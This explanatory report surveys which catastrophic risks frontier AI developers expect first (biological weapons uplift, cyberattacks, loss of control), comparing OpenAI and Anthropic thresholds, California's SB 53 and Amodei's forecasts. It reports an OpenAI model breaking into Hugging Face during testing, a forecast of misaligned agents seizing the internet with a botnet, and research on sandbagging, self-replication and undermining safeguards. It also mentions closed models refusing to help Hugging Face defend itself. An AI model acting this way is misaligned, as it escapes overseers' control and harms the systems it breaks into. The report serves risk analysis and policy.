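# The First Serious Dangers That AI Developers Expect From Frontier Models

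## What it means to call a danger the first

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have said publicly which serious harms they expect those models to make possible first. They most often name biological weapons and cyberattacks, followed by harmful actions that an AI system takes without being asked to. "First dangerous scenario" is an informal description, and people can mean different things by both "first" and "danger".

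A person who wants to hurt others might ask a model for help in making a pathogen and get the skill they lacked. An AI system might also break into another company's computers while a company is testing it, even though nobody intends any harm. The pathogen case is a forecast, but a break-in has already happened. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing.

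### The working vocabulary

Both cases involve a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. OpenAI's Astra is an example from 2026. Lawmakers needed something easier to measure than capability, so the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, combined with a test of the developer's revenue or research spending. It added that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, which would make any fixed threshold less reliable each year.

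The Hugging Face case also involves an AI agent, which is a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A chatbot produces text, such as an explanation of how a program might fail. If the same model has a terminal and a goal, it can also run a command, read the result and try something else.

A pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from a model's ability to a specific harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, builds each pathway around three points: a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard, not yet a harm, because it also serves medical research. Much has to happen between the hazard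 and the event, and an attacker can fail or be stopped at any stage.

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where the AI model changes the outcome. A threat model for biology might describe a lone attacker with an undergraduate science degree, list the stages of the attempt, and identify the one where an AI model's advice would replace a missing expert. Chin is wary of the term because "threat modeling" in cybersecurity implies a hostile actor, and some AI risks have none. The break-in during a test is one such risk, so the definition above includes "who or what".

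Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available means, such as internet search. A model gives novice uplift if it helps a chemistry student finish a job that the student would otherwise have given up on after a week of searching. It gives expert uplift if it saves a trained team six months.

Companies turn such judgments into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards or restrict a model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step.

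One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It should block a request for help with a weapon but allow a question about how vaccines work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "classifier guards" among the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse, with exemptions for trusted users because the classifiers might otherwise block their legitimate work.

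A classifier protects only the copies of a model that the developer runs. An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A person who downloads one can run it at home and alter it, without the developer's classifier screening requests or answers. Theft of a closed model's parameters has much the same effect. Anthropic says in its June proposal that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal it.

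### Misuse and accident

Chin distinguishes misuse from accidents by intent, so the pathogen case is misuse because a person intends the harm, and the break-in is an accident because nobody does. California's lawmakers made a similar division in the findings that open their statute, which cite catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

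A company can guard against misuse by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious requests, but neither step helps when a model goes wrong in the company's own test environment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds, therefore has one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against a misaligned model, meaning one whose behavior departs from what its developers intended. When a model reaches the "High" level in biology or chemistry, one step below Critical, OpenAI requires the safeguards against malicious users before outside release. At the same level in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to act on its own for long periods and get around the technical limits on its activity could undermine the company's ability to track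 every other risk.

An "accident" can be more than a system performing badly. Chin separates intent from competence. A model may fail at something people want, or it may succeed at something they do not want, such as breaking into a company, which takes skill. More capable models should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they can also succeed at a wider range of unwanted things.

Intent is also awkward to apply to a machine, and the California statute doesn't require anyone to prove it. The statute covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight if the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

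### Why uplift needs a baseline

Withholding or restricting a model prevents only the harm that would not have happened without the model, which is why uplift is measured against what people can already do. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with internet search alone, and 25 of 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is five percentage points. If 25 had completed it with search alone, the uplift would be zero, even if the model's answers looked alarming.

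OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they could have managed with unlimited use of those tools. OpenAI also tracks a category of danger most closely only if the harm is "net new", that is, if the same actor could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools. California's lawmakers similarly excluded from their definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form.

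A model's ability to state dangerous facts therefore proves little, since libraries also hold dangerous facts. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Its lowest risk tier for biological and chemical weapons includes models that give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The next tier starts where a model's help resembles direct contact with a subject expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and lets the person fix what goes wrong. OpenAI also notes that someone trying to make a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material and specialized equipment, which text cannot provide.

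Tests of models have the same problem. A perfect score on a virology exam shows only that a model can pass the exam. OpenAI says that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may later draw more out of it. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. A company that announces stronger safeguards may therefore have measured uplift, or it may only have become unable to rule it out.

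OpenAI compares its models with what was available in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so that baseline includes search engines and textbooks but no chatbots of the present kind. A new model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold while adding nothing to what a rival's model already offers. The California exclusion works the same way, because the public source has to be something "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This sort of baseline is useful for judging whether AI as a whole has made an attack easier, but it is a poor guide to whether holding back one particular model would help.

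### How bad counts as catastrophic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The California statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold is at least twenty times higher for deaths and injuries and a hundred times higher in dollars.

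OpenAI's definition also counts economic damage, which is broader than the property damage the statute counts, since a week in which hospitals or banks cannot operate costs a great deal but may destroy nothing. The statute requires a single incident, and OpenAI's definition does not. The statute also applies only when the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in the ways described above, or evades the control of its developer or user. Read literally, the statute leaves out a cyberattack that a person carries out with a model's help and supervises throughout, whatever it costs.

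These numbers could have been different. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. OpenAI now uses two thresholds. Its Frontier Governance Framework follows the law's scale, with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses, and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no number. The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", although its June proposal recommends that governments adopt a definition in line with California's. Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths.

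A cyberattack by an unsupervised agent that destroyed $2 billion of property and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in Sacramento and would fall far short of one under OpenAI's older framework. With a low bar, the first catastrophe could plausibly be an expensive accident. With a bar at millions of deaths, few pathways other than the biological ones remain in contention. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its figures may change.)

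### Earliest, largest, or most in need of a head start

"First" can mean at least three things in this debate. The first danger may be the earliest to arrive, the largest in expected harm (the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause), or the one people should prepare for before the others, which depends on how long the preparations take.

The earliest danger, the worst danger and the one to prepare for first can all be different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain kind of cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of happening within a few years and would kill 20 people, while a biological attack has a 0.1 percent chance of happening and would kill one million. The cyberattack will probably come earlier, but the biological attack has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, a hundred times the cyberattack's 10. The date to start preparing is the date of the danger minus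 the time it takes to build the defenses. If a danger is due in 2032 and the defenses take six years to build, work has to start in 2026. Work on a danger due in 2028 can start later than that if engineers can fix it in a few months, even though the danger arrives four years sooner.

The dangers themselves also rank differently depending on whether "first" means earliest, most severe or most in need of early preparation. The break-in at Hugging Face has a strong claim to be earlier than any biological catastrophe because it has already happened. On severity, OpenAI warns that the spread of an ability to create novel biological agents of the worst class could cause millions of deaths, and it puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological threats are potentially more severe. Expected harm also depends on probability, which experts disagree about more than severity. As for preparation,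 Anthropic argues that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and that nobody can set them up in the middle of a crisis. That is a reason to start preparing for biological attacks early, even if one thinks they are a long way off.

OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement, the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research, is a purer case of preparing early. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Such a model hurts nobody by doing this, but OpenAI tracks the ability because AI might later automate AI research entirely, and the safety research and security needed for that stage have to be well advanced by then.

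Company lists often combine these senses of "first". Anthropic chose the four risks in its June proposal (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research) because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. A danger can be on such a list even if no one predicts that it will arrive before the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did predict timing when he testified to the US Senate in 2023 about biological attacks. Such a prediction can turn out to be too early, too late or entirely wrong.

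## What company leaders have named as the first danger

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on July 25, 2023, sorts the dangers by how soon Amodei expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy, false statements and propaganda, were already present or nearly so. In the medium term, two to three years away, he thought models might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from systems that act in the world on their own and that people struggle to control. At the extreme, these systems could threaten humanity as a whole.

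*A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he had given the same list two weeks earlier at a conference in Utah. He tied the long-term risks to "agency", meaning that a model takes actions as well as producing text. He told the audience not to "freak out" about these risks, because they were not going to happen tomorrow.

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term. In his written testimony, he wanted tests for national security risks, including the misuse of biology, to come before all others because of their "mix of imminence and severity". He told the panel it was an "alarming combination", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Biased answers were a more immediate problem but much less deadly, and a system beyond human control would be worse but seemed further off. Biology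 ranked highest on imminence and severity together, which is close to ranking by expected harm. He also argued that lawmakers find distant and abstract risks hard to deal with, and that work on the nearer ones would serve as practice.

The evidence came from a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing biological harm require specialized knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the study tested whether the models of 2023 could supply it. They could for some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei offered senators a private briefing on the results and said that the officials Anthropic had briefed found them disquieting. The public text leaves out the number of steps, the success rates and who did the testing, so outsiders can't check the finding.

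He also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, but wrote only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible in those fields. Biology may have come first on his list partly because the company had just spent half a year working on it.

### What the extrapolation assumes

Amodei then said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of two to three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. That could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

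He based the time frame on the growth of three factors whose product he took as a rough measure of an AI system's power. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, the speed of each chip was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the training algorithms was doubling roughly every year. Combined, these rates give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year. That compounds to between 32 and 400 times over two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 times over three.

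That range is wide, but the harder problem is that Amodei gave no rule for predicting what laboratory knowledge a model would gain from a given increase in computing power. He had watched models pick up abilities as they grew, such as telling a good joke, which people had thought absurd for an AI system two years earlier. This is a fair reason to expect that models would get better at biology, but a weaker reason to expect that they would master every missing step by a certain date, since the last steps may be much harder than the early ones.

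Reliability matters too, because an attacker who fails at one step may fail altogether. If an attempt has ten steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, it succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If better advice raises each step to 95 percent, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. A somewhat more reliable model can therefore make a large difference, which counts in favor of Amodei's forecast. But if two of the ten steps depend on manual skill and the attacker has a 20 percent chance at each, even perfect advice on the other eight leaves the attempt with a 4 percent chance of success.

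Amodei described the study as one about knowledge, but laboratory work also takes practice. A model can help a beginner after a failed experiment only if the beginner notices what went wrong and can describe it. Researchers later ran a laboratory trial with novices to test how much such help achieves. An attacker would also need equipment and materials, which a model can help someone look for but cannot supply. The forecast covers these obstacles only if "all the missing pieces" includes them, and the description of the study doesn't suggest that it tested for them.

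Amodei's argument doesn't require many people to want to carry out an attack, and he made no claim about how many would. If one in a million capable people were willing, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01 among 10,000 capable people and 10 among ten million. This assumes that people who get the capability from a model are as likely to be willing as those who spent years training for it. The true number would be higher than 10 if years of training tend to weed out people who want to kill, and lower if violent people mostly prefer simpler weapons or give up when the work gets tedious.

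I don't think the extrapolation is unreasonable, but its claim that models would know more is better supported than its claim that this knowledge would be enough.

### Amodei's order in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay also discusses loss of control, the danger Amodei had called long-term in 2023. Some writers predict disaster because they expect a powerful AI system to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, which Amodei called a "hidden assumption". If he is right, loss of control is a possible result of how developers train their systems, not the default. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied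 that those writers had carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assumed it.

Five months later, Amodei put the dangers in an explicit order in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's policy proposal. He wrote that cyber risk had arrived, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he thought had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Biological risks "may soon follow", he wrote, and serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind".

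This contradicts the testimony less than it seems to, because in 2023 he was telling senators what most deserved attention, and in 2026 he was describing the order in which dangers would arrive. Still, he had expected the dangerous period for biology to begin between July 2025 and July 2026, and with about a month of that window left, he was writing about the dangerous period in the future tense.

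Amodei also wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day produce biological weapons that threatened millions, but did not know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. The company therefore chose to support laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules that would require outside testing for the four risks in Anthropic's proposal and let the government block a model's release.

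The order shifted again within three months. On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", partly in response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if no one died. He also disclosed that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

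In June he had placed autonomy last, but by September he was predicting that this danger would arrive between March and September 2027. His three categories had also begun to overlap. Agents that seize the internet without orders are both a cyber danger and an autonomy danger, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first. The forecast is also conditional on agents becoming more capable while their alignment gets no better.

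Amodei's latest statement is "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", from November 30, 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and was assigning more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Misuse remained a concern, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. But several of the new measures deal with AI systems that help build their successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model for AI research, and Entrepreneur adds that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait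 of 60 to 90 days.

Part 2 also explains why Amodei's forecasts are conditional. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He thinks the right choices can make them very small. The blogger, a frequent critic of Anthropic, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and never explains how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. The objection matters for judging the forecasts because, if a danger fails to appear, Amodei can credit the safeguards, while someone who never believed in the danger can cite the same result as support.

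### The other leaders

The heads of the other large American companies have often spoken through joint statements. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called for giving the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as "pandemics and nuclear war", as the South China Morning Post reported in *Tencent boss Pony Ma wants to develop AI tech*. Amodei told the Senate that he had signed it too. The statement compares AI with pandemics as a danger but doesn't predict that AI will cause one.

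In June 2026, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter that warned of biological weapons made with the help of AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. These leaders of competing companies agreed that the danger was serious enough to call for more safeguards, but their signatures don't show that they expect it before any other. Amodei wrote that same month that cyber risk had come first, and Altman has forecast a major cyberattack in 2026. The letter also doesn't show whether Hassabis, Suleyman and Wang would each have ranked biological weapons first.

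Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, spoke for himself at a scientific symposium in Hong Kong in November 2026. He is a former OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent in 2025. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, he said that the cyber abilities of AI models, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a level at which harm was entirely possible. Amodei had listed the two dangers in the same order in June. Yao also said that companies that release open models, in China or elsewhere, had to take these dangers seriously. He expected biology to be harder to control than cybersecurity, because legitimate biological research is harder to tell apart from misuse.

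Yao's warning carries some weight because he works at Tencent. In August 2023 the South China Morning Post observed that Chinese executives were less vocal about the dangers of AI than Western ones. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had written of possible "huge pain" without saying what he meant. Tencent also releases open-weight models, so a scientist there has no obvious commercial reason to make such models sound dangerous. Yao still favors a mix of open and closed models, according to Inc. Russia, which also notes that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to defend itself against a cyberattack after closed American models refused to help.

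Tencent had released its new model, Hy4, shortly before the talk. The company filtered material on offensive hacking out of the training data to make the model less useful to attackers, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also reported that Hy4 remained well below the company's threshold for high risk in biology, according to An ninh Thủ đô, so Yao's warning was about future models. He also announced plans for laboratories in which AI systems would run complex experiments from start to finish, Inc. Russia reported. Such laboratories could speed up medical research, but they would also weaken one objection to Amodei's extrapolation, because people who can have a machine do the work need less hands-on skill.

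### What leaders tell Axios in private

Axios reported in July 2026 that it privately asks almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all of them name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop. Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely.

The column gives no names, count or dates for the conversations, so "almost all" could mean nine people out of ten or forty out of forty-five. Readers also can't tell whether those who answered are the same people who signed the June letter. If they are, the private answers and the public letter are largely one piece of evidence. Even if they are different people, industry leaders read the same reports and hire from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. Since nobody is on record, no one can later ask a particular person why their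 prediction was wrong.

The Axios account is evidence that fear of pathogens is common among the leaders Axios talks to, and that they express it when they aren't named. This counts against the idea that they bring up pathogens only for show. But a leader who talks to a reporter in confidence may still hope to influence the coverage, and fear of pathogens is a convenient argument for companies that keep their models closed.

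People asked what worries them most tend to name the worst thing they consider possible, even if they expect other dangers to come first. The private answers are therefore good evidence of which dangers leaders consider most severe, but poor evidence of which ones they expect earliest.

The expected attacker has also changed. Amodei's testimony was mainly about novice uplift, in which a wider range of people gain abilities that only specialists had. The scenario in Axios is closer to expert uplift, since it begins with a state-backed group or a well-resourced individual using a powerful model to design something new. The two call for different evidence, because a trial that found no benefit for beginners would be weak evidence about whether a model helps a trained team.

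Axios supported its account with a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks. They gave a 12 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A costly cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify, so neither figure is the probability of an engineered pandemic.

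### How the 2023 forecast turned out

"Two to three years" from the hearing is the period from July 25, 2025, to July 25, 2026. Amodei predicted what models would be able to do in that period, not that an attack would take place, so the absence of an attack does not make his prediction wrong.

The general part of Amodei's forecast was mostly accurate. He expected models to become much better at science and engineering, and in June 2026 he wrote that they produced most of the code at major AI companies and had made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. This is his assessment of his own forecast, though the change in programming is hard to dispute. He had also listed cybersecurity among the fields where people might misuse AI on a large scale. By his account, that risk had arrived before the forecast period ended, and The Standard wrote in November about a series of AI-driven cyberattacks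 around the world.

His predicted order of the risks was less accurate. In 2023 he had classed systems escaping control as a long-term risk that would come after the misuse of biology. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, within the period he had given for medium-term risks. The break-in was an early case of the "challenges in controlling" AI systems that he had expected later, though it was far less serious than the threat to humanity at the end of his scale.

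The claim about biology is the hardest to judge, partly because it exists in two versions. In writing, Amodei warned that AI could fill in all the missing pieces if safeguards were not in place. As Fox News quoted him, his sentence at the hearing had no such condition and ended with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". If read as an unconditional prediction, the spoken version looks wrong, or at least early. By July 2026, nobody had shown that many more people could carry out such an attack, and Amodei was still writing that biological risks might soon follow.

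The written version of the claim describes what would happen without safeguards, but Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse some biological requests by the time of the hearing, and developers added stronger protections in 2025. Testing the claim directly would mean giving untrained people an unprotected model and seeing whether they could complete every step, which nobody could responsibly let them do.

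Models with weaker safeguards offer an indirect check on Amodei's forecast. He had warned in the testimony that not every developer would act responsibly and that people could repurpose open models. In February 2025, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* discussed the willingness of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to generate information about bioweapons. Safeguards were therefore uneven, and an open model able to supply all the missing pieces would have tested his claim. Tencent's Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models at release, according to Inc. Russia. Four months after the forecast period ended, Tencent rated it well below high risk in biology. This suggests the forecast was too early for open models. However, Tencent was assessing its own model, and its rating doesn't settle what the strongest closed models could have done without their safeguards.

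Amodei also spoke of a "substantial risk" and never gave a number. The ability's absence would be considerable evidence against a forecast of 80 percent, but very little against one of 20 percent. The biological part of his forecast is therefore unproven, with some evidence that it was too early. The cyber part, which he had mentioned almost in passing, came true on time.

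## How companies choose and rank the dangers they test for

The order of dangers in Amodei's personal forecast changed between June and September 2026. Companies' written policies on which dangers to test for before a release change more slowly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most useful one to start with because it gives explicit rules for which dangers it covers.

OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023 and replaced it on April 15, 2025. The 2025 version still appeared to be in force in early December 2026, although OpenAI had announced in August that it was writing a new one. OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company has meanwhile changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*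 (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it. The 2025 text remains the reference for how OpenAI chooses which dangers to test for.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI measures each tracked capability before every major release and prepares safeguards in advance.

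"Plausible" means that someone can describe a causal pathway from the model to severe harm. This is a low bar, because the pathway must be complete but doesn't need an estimated probability. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for harm. The severity bar and the "net new" test, with its baseline of 2021, are described earlier. The last criterion requires that people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it once the event has happened.

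A pathogen made by a novice meets all five criteria fairly easily. There is a traceable route from a model's laboratory advice to a release. OpenAI measures the danger with expert-written tests that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release, and it can add laboratory studies. An outbreak could kill thousands, and in 2021 a person with basic training and a search engine probably could not have caused one. Nobody can take back an infection once it has begun to spread. Measurement is the weakest point, because most of the tests cover knowledge and a real attempt also takes manual skill.

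An attack on infrastructure, such as a power grid, is easier to measure, because testers can give a model a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. Severity is harder to establish, because a blackout of a few days would be expensive but would probably fall short of OpenAI's threshold. Government hackers had already attacked power grids before 2021, so the outcome isn't new. But "net new" also covers who carries out the attack and what it costs, so an attack that once required a state agency would qualify if a small gang could now manage it. The harm is immediate, which is enough under OpenAI's wording even if engineers can restore the power a week later.

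Mass persuasion meets the criteria least well. Researchers can describe how it might cause serious harm, for instance through a flood of tailored messages that sets off ethnic violence, and they can measure how far a conversation with a model moves someone's opinion. But a shift of a few points on a survey is a poor guide to whether thousands of people will die. Propaganda is also an old danger, even if it now costs less to produce, and its effects usually build up over months in which other people can answer it.

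OpenAI's list is consistent with this reading. It has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Below them are five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet measure as rigorously: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), "sandbagging" (underperforming on safety tests), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

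### What High and Critical require

A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

In biology, a model reaches High if it could help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process through connected laboratory equipment with no human involved. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security holes that matter in practice. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate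 safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the update when Astra did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI had made only a preliminary assessment of Astra and could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold.

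The decision depends partly on judgment. Automated tests with preset scores come first, and slower studies by outside experts may follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described this structure as more sensible than the 2023 version, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never says how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

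OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the older policy, under which OpenAI would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk.

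### Persuasion, manipulation and nuclear weapons

OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category because persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society, such as labels that record where an image or video came from. It now relies on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. An October 2026 revision of the Model Spec made "human agency" one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Sixteen months after the removal, Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's categories.

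The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagreed with the argument. He quoted OpenAI's 2023 Critical threshold, which described content able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they had good reason to resist. He accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track the extreme kind.

OpenAI's reasons apply better to ordinary propaganda than to this extreme case. Labels and fact-checking can weaken a campaign of false news stories, but they would do little against a system able to talk almost anyone, including the employees who are supposed to supervise it, into almost anything. However, a company that runs persuasion tests needs to know which score should worry it, and that score is hard to set because changing someone's mind is so far removed from killing thousands of people.

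Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework uses "critical capability levels" much as OpenAI uses High and Critical. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in particular high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind said the addition applied its earlier research on how AI systems manipulate people. Limiting the definition to particular settings makes the danger easier to test for than persuasion in general. The definition also does not require the harm to be immediate, which is the OpenAI criterion that mass persuasion most clearly fails to meet.

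The two companies' approaches to manipulation differ less than their main frameworks do. OpenAI has a section on harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal-compliance document mentioned earlier. OpenAI says that document also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers must assess. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation for regulators, even though it no longer ranks manipulation with bioweapons and cyberattacks in its main framework.

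OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its tracked list at the same time as persuasion, but for a different reason. The danger is severe, but most of the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles mentioned earlier also remain even if a model knows the design. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about such weapons and tests whether they do. It promises to consult the US government on stronger safeguards if a model could meaningfully help someone build one. Within the category, it gives nuclear weapons priority over radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because it expects nuclear weapons to do much more harm. Google DeepMind keeps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single category.

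### Anthropic's thresholds and the change to CB-2

Anthropic has no list of criteria like OpenAI's. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, sets four thresholds: CB-1, CB-2, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy has no specific threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic named them among the four main risks in its June policy proposal and rates its models' cyber abilities separately in its system cards.

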